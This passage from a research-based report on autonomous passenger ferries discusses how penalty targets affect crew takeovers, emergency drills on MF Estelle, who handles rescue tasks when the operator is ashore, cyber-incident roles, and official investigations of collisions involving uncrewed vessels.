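The timing of takeovers would be more informative. If crews were hesitating, they might take over closer to the quay, at higher speed or after more alarms than before, and near misses might increase. If the software had improved, takeovers should become rarer without happening any later. Researchers could also check whether cautious takeovers become less common towards the end of a long run, when crews have more to lose by intervening but the danger is the same.

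A simulator experiment could test whether penalties delay takeovers without putting passengers at risk. Two groups of experienced officers would supervise the same ambiguous approaches, with a financial penalty for each takeover in one group only. Researchers would compare how often and how early each group took control. Participants would know that nobody could get hurt, so the experiment might overstate the influence of money. Comparing the results with logs from real ferries would help correct for this.

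### Changing what the company pays for

The roads administration could keep its targets and still reduce the pressure on individual decisions. It could exclude takeovers that crews make in good faith for safety, judging them by what the operator knew at the time. It could also base penalties on cases where the automation signals that it needs help or fails to complete a manoeuvre, which would still give the company a strong incentive to improve the software.

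Each solution has a weakness. If the company decides which takeovers were for safety, it has an incentive to classify as many as possible that way. If the roads administration decides, crews may worry that officials will second-guess them. If only the automation's requests count, developers have an incentive to make it issue fewer, even when a takeover is needed. An independent reviewer who regularly examined a sample of takeovers, and some crossings where nobody intervened, could detect both kinds of manipulation.

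Manual practice would need its own exemption. A target of 80 per cent would let crews steer by hand regularly, as those on the Korsvika did, but a 20-day run without any intervention would not. If practice crossings counted against the run, the crew would have to stop practising for almost three weeks, and might then have to take control without recent practice when it was not an exercise.

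## Who acts in an emergency when the crew is ashore?

A remote operator may prevent a collision by taking control in time, but can't throw a lifebuoy. If a passenger falls off MF Estelle, the one operator on board has to act as captain, lookout and rescuer. RISE's *Rethinking Emergency Response on Autonomous Ferries* describes the EMERGE project, which examined what would happen to this work if the ferry sailed with nobody in charge on board. The Swedish Transport Administration funded the project, and Torghatten took part. A Torghatten employee co-wrote both studies on the ferry.

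### One operator and a person overboard

In the first study, Bram and colleagues compared the company's written procedure with what three mariners did in three drills. Two drills followed the current arrangement, with one operator aboard and the company's safety officer on the telephone. In the third, one mariner steered from the ferry's covered bridge as if from a remote operations centre, while another worked on deck. A life vest in the water represented the missing person. The researchers recorded the drills, interviewed the mariners and had them rate the difficulty of each task on a seven-point scale.

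The lone operators found it hardest to get close to the vest. They steered towards it from the bridge, then walked out on deck to prepare the rescue equipment. By then the vest had drifted away, so they had to go back and forth several times. One operator set the ferry to hold its position but forgot to press the emergency stop before going to the rescue gate. The automation restarted the thrusters, which pushed the vest away.

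In one drill, someone shut down the wrong pair of thrusters because the controls were confusing. In another, the operator's telephone fell into the water during the call. The mariners also knew from experience that the rescue sling would hardly come off its pole if they attached it as the procedure required, so they used only a few of the clips.

A second person made the work easier, because one mariner could stay at the rescue gate on deck and call out the direction and distance of the vest while the other steered. But the mariner on deck sometimes lost sight of the vest while preparing the equipment, and the one steering could hardly find it on the camera images. The mariners said the ferry's lidar can pick up birds and canoeists, but it did not detect the vest. Several attempts to reach the vest failed in this drill as well.

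One drill with a remote operator is too few to show how much time the arrangement would save. The vest was probably harder to see than a person and drifted quickly, which made the task harder than a real rescue in some ways. But the drills took place in daylight and mild weather, and the "remote" operator could still feel the ferry move, which made the task easier.

### An exercise without a crew

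In the second study, Costa and colleagues treated the ferry as uncrewed, with one operator as master on the covered bridge. Three members of the Stockholm Fire Department acted as rescuers and three researchers as passengers. The national rescue coordination centre was on standby. Everyone had a briefing on the scenarios beforehand.

The exercise had three stages:

1. A dummy fell overboard in mid-crossing. The operator raised the alarm and held the ferry nearby, a passenger threw a lifebuoy, and divers recovered the dummy.
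2. A simulated battery fire filled the passenger deck with smoke. The operator guided the passengers onto a rescue boat.
3. The operator lost control of the ferry, which drifted towards an obstacle. The operator anchored it remotely, and the firefighters towed it and then tried to steer it to the dock from its own bridge.

The operator felt much calmer than when acting as captain in safety drills on board, and thought this could help with decisions. But the operator also warned that the work could feel like a video game if the screens did not make the danger obvious. At the busiest moments, the operator had to watch the ferry while dealing with the radio, the rescue organisations and the passengers, which they described as "too many external links".

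Costa and colleagues made the exercise possible by assuming that several problems were already solved. The operator could start the firefighting system below deck remotely, which nobody can do on the real ferry, and the fire was out before the rescuers arrived. The researchers also assumed that the operator knew how many passengers were on board and could detect and follow a person in the water, which Bram's drills had shown to be difficult. The exercise was therefore a useful test of how people coordinate a rescue, but it gave little evidence about whether the ferry could safely operate without its crew.

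### Man overboard, minute by minute

Suppose a passenger falls from an uncrewed ferry like MF Estelle halfway across. Neither study reports how long each of the first steps took, so the early times in the table are only illustrative. The firefighters estimated that a rescue boat would take about 15 minutes to arrive, or up to 45 if their crews were busy.

| Minute | Task | Today | With the operator ashore |
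|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Notice the fall | Operator or a passenger | **No clear owner** |
| 1 | Stop the ferry | Operator | Remote operator |
| 1 | Throw a lifebuoy | Operator | **No clear owner** |
| 1–15 | Keep the person in sight | Operator, or a passenger who agrees to help | **No clear owner** |
| 2 | Call the rescue services | Operator | Remote operator |
| 2 | Speak to the passengers | Operator | Remote operator |
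| 3 | Move closer and stop the thrusters near the person | Operator | Remote operator |
| 3–15 | Get the person out before help arrives | Operator | **No clear owner** |
| 15–45 | Recover the person if still in the water | Rescue services | Rescue services |
| Afterwards | Decide to resume the service | Operator, presumably with the company | **No clear owner** |

MF Estelle has no dedicated system for detecting a person in the water. At its average speed, the ferry would move about 60 metres further from the person for every half-minute that nobody noticed. Another passenger could raise the alarm if the ferry had an obvious way for passengers to contact the operator. A passenger travelling alone at night would have nobody to raise it. The operator might later see an empty deck and not know whether the passenger had got off before the crossing.

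Not knowing how many people are on board also makes the rescue harder. The firefighters wanted this number early on because they have to decide whether to send divers and how many people to look for. It is hard to establish on a small ferry without a passenger list. Costa and colleagues suggest counting passengers automatically or checking the video afterwards.

In the exercise, the passenger who threw the lifebuoy and kept watching the dummy was a researcher who knew what was about to happen. Real passengers might be children or too frightened to help. The operator can ask them to throw a lifebuoy or point at the person in the water, but the company can't count on them to do it.

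Even the tasks that clearly belong to the remote operator depend on information from the ferry. The operator should stop the thrusters on the side nearest the person in the water, but may not be able to see which side that is. Stopping them also makes the ferry harder to hold in place. If the operator moves the ferry away to be safe, the rescuers lose a useful marker, and a passenger may no longer be able to reach the person with a lifebuoy.

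Nobody in the exercise had to decide when the ferry could resume service, because the exercise moved on to a fire. The remote operator could judge whether the ferry was fit to sail. But the rescue leader might want it to stay as a marker or because the passengers were witnesses, and the company might want to keep it out of service until the cause of the incident was known. Under the written procedure for the present ferry, the operator goes to shore after the rescue, which at least postpones the decision.

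### Command after the rescuers board

The participants in the exercise agreed that the remote operator remained captain when the firefighters came aboard. The firefighters followed the operator's instructions without taking responsibility for the ferry, but they became responsible for each passenger who stepped onto the rescue boat. If read literally, IMO's rule that a master must be aboard whenever anyone else is aboard would not allow this arrangement on a cargo ship.

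The firefighters were less sure they could carry it out. They normally rely on a crew who know the vessel, and one said some colleagues might not feel comfortable "fidgeting with a computer screen", even with instructions. With no crew to help, the rescue service might also have to send more people. Its usual team has three members, or as many as eight when it needs divers.

The agreement on command would be hardest to follow if the connection to the shore failed completely. The exercise did not test this, since the operator could still drop the anchor after losing control of the ferry. In a complete failure, the firefighters would have to act alone unless they could reach the operator by radio or telephone. They would need to know beforehand which controls they were allowed to use.

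The participants also could not settle where rescue ends and salvage, the saving of property, begins. Towing a ferry full of passengers away from danger is clearly part of a rescue. Once the passengers are safe, the fire service may have less reason to tow the ferry, but the empty ferry could still drift into somebody else's boat.

### Who leads in a cyber incident?

A person overboard is easy to recognise as an emergency, but in a cyber incident the people in charge may first have to work out whether they have one. In *Developing Human-Autonomy Teaming Strategies for Maritime Cyber Security Resilience*, Palbar Misas, Tam and Jones interviewed 76 people from 16 countries about cyber attacks on uncrewed vessels. The interviews took place between April and October 2024 and lasted 54 minutes on average. Participants included people from shipping companies, equipment makers and regulators, as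 well as researchers and 12 deck cadets. Twenty-one were former mariners with officers' certificates. The interviewers grouped the answers into themes and counted how often each came up.

The interviewees compared the autonomous navigation system of a fully autonomous ship to a junior officer of the watch. The system would steer the ship while the master and the remote operator oversaw it. They estimated that it would do 99 per cent of the tasks and leave people the critical decisions it could not make safely. This figure illustrates the relationship and is not based on measurement.

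The comparison works less well during an attack. The threats the interviewees mentioned most often were jamming and false satellite signals. A master can ask a junior officer how they know the ship's position, but a navigation system receiving false signals may display a wrong position just as it would a correct one. The operator would have to check the position against radar or another independent source, then decide whether the equipment had failed or someone was interfering with it. The interviewees said the industry finds this distinction difficult.

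They expected the work to fall to several people:

- **Remote operator.** This person would be the first human line of defence, and would need to recognise an incident and know enough technical vocabulary to explain it.
- **Cyber analyst.** Most of the investigation would go to a specialist in or near the centre, because the interviewees doubted that one person could do both jobs.
- **Chief engineer and centre management.** They would work closely with the operator and the analyst.
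- **Master.** The master would remain responsible for the vessel, but the interviewees did not think the master should bear full command responsibility while the navigation system was steering, because the master might not know what was happening.

The last view conflicts with the IMO's principle that the master is responsible at all times, but the interviewees gave an example of the capability gap that Leite Neves da Luz described. In their example, a security team, possibly at another company, might discover an attack that makes the ship unseaworthy and fail to tell the master.

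Palbar Misas and colleagues leave open who should take charge. Their interviewees wanted companies to work through scenarios to find out which team and person should lead in each. Such an exercise might start with whether to disconnect the ferry from its network. An analyst could want to do this to stop an attack from spreading, while the operator needs the connection to steer and to talk to passengers. The operator's need is probably more urgent when the ferry is near a quay. But disconnecting may be safer if the attacker is already sending steering commands and the ferry can stop or anchor by itself.

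The study is a good guide to what people in the industry worry about, but it did not test any division of work. Its theme counts show how much people talked about each theme, which partly depends on the questions. The researchers say they would have liked to include more remote operators and current vessel traffic services staff. One of the study's sponsors, the Cyber-SHIP Lab, provides cyber security training, which the researchers conclude underpins all the other strategies.

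### What official investigators have found

On 10 August 2024, a 45-foot motorboat ran into an uncrewed research vessel on Lake Erie, off Monroe, Michigan. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) was using the 16-foot vessel to study harmful algae. NOAA (2024) recorded that the two vessels were still stuck together when they were towed ashore.

The US National Transportation Safety Board published its findings on the Lake Erie accident in October 2026. According to the findings, quoted in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding* (Swanson, 2026), the remote pilot "passively monitored" the vessel from ashore while it was in a mode that returned it automatically whenever it drifted more than 150 feet from its position. The investigators judged passive monitoring insufficient in an area with many pleasure boats.

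NOAA said soon after the collision that someone monitored the vessel every 20 minutes, according to Marine Industry News' *Collision between a boat and uncrewed vessel raises safety concerns*. A motorboat travelling at 20 knots covers about 12 kilometres in that time. The pilot could therefore follow the routine, see an empty lake at one check and miss a boat that approached before the next. The pilot was a standby operator in the usual sense only if the vessel could detect the boat and alert them.

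The motorboat's driver never saw the vessel, which stood only about a foot above the water. The vessel was broadcasting its position, but the driver had no equipment to receive the signal, had folded down the radar mast and was not monitoring the radio. The investigators nevertheless addressed all six recommendations to organisations. They want NOAA to match remote monitoring to each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location. They also want NOAA and the manufacturer to make the vessels easier to see, and the US Coast Guard to set national safety standards.

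This officially supports the idea that companies must define how closely a remote operator should watch. The Coast Guard has tried to do something similar nationally. It drafted a circular in 2020 and had an instruction in draft from 2021, both meant to cover roles and responsibilities, among other things. Swanson quotes the investigators as saying that the Coast Guard had issued neither by the time of their report.

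An investigation by the British government's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB) may add to this. On 19 September 2025, the crew transfer vessel Iceni Legend hit and sank X18, a 4.58-metre uncrewed survey vessel, in a wind farm off the coast of Suffolk. Nobody was hurt. MAIB's *Interim report on the investigation of the collision* (2026) lists the weather, the ability of the two vessels to see and communicate with each other, and the rules for uncrewed vessels as subjects of the investigation, but does not mention what X18's remote operator was doing. *Collision between an uncrewed surface vessel (USV) and a crew transfer vessel*, from the confidential reporting programme CHIRP, probably describes the same accident. In this account, the crewed vessel was heading into the reflection of a bright sun and its crew did not see the low craft.

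MAIB's interim report gives only basic facts, so the lack of any finding on roles is not evidence that X18's operator kept a good watch or that the division of work was clear. MAIB has finished investigating but is still drafting the full report, which may discuss the operator. The full report is unlikely to settle who was to blame, because British investigators are allowed to apportion blame only as far as needed to explain an accident.

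Both collisions involved small survey craft with nobody aboard, so they reveal little about evacuating a ferry, and the published accounts describe no handover. An older American investigation of a crewed warship better shows how a handover can fail. In 2017 the destroyer USS John S McCain collided with the tanker Alnic MC near Singapore, and sailors died. As Palbar Misas and colleagues recount, the crew thought they had lost steering, and they mishandled the controls while transferring them. They were all on the same ship and could talk directly, which a crew and a remote centre could not do if their connection failed.

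### Proposed remedies

Joint drills are arguably the best way to find problems. The exercises on MF Estelle revealed the trouble with the telephone and the thruster controls, and also that rescuers had to jump onto a ledge to board. Costa and colleagues recommend shared training for operators and rescuers, and participants in the cyber study wanted exercises that included suppliers and vessel traffic staff. Nobody has yet shown that such training makes a later rescue faster. Repeating the man-overboard exercise with the same teams, and with a control group that had not practised together, could test this.

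Written task lists would help most with tasks that nobody is responsible for, such as deciding when to resume the service. The earlier CRIOP workshop also called for an analysis of the operator's tasks. But the written procedure for MF Estelle already listed the steps of a rescue, and the mariners had to depart from it to make the equipment work. They also added a useful habit of telling the person ashore what they were doing, so that this person could notice a missed step. A company should therefore test a list in drills before relying on it.

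**Local responders** can take over the recovery and medical care, but they arrive too late to help in the first minutes. Simple changes to the ferry could help them once they arrive. The firefighters asked for handles, fenders all the way round and more places to board, and suggested a small panel with the same few emergency buttons on every autonomous ferry. Ferries could follow the system already used in buildings on land, where firefighters can use an electronic key to reach plans and safety controls. The ferry's operator suggested running two ferries so that one could rescue people from the other. This would work only if both were always in service, and regulators might not accept it as a substitute for the usual rescue equipment.

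**Better equipment** could help people on the ferry before anyone else arrives. The operator thought a ladder would be more realistic than the sling and that automatic detection of people in the water was essential. Recorded messages could tell passengers that help is coming, and a separate safety centre could answer general questions from passengers on many ferries. The participants suggested these measures, and the researchers have not tested them.

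The case for using **passenger-facing staff** is somewhat stronger, because one of Bram's drills included a person on deck and a remote operator. The person on deck could keep watch, prepare the equipment and attempt the rescue without running back to steer. That person was a trained mariner, so a host who mainly sells tickets would need to practise the same tasks. Four of the five tasks that now lack a clear owner would then have one. The company would still have to settle whether the host or the operator decides when to sail again.
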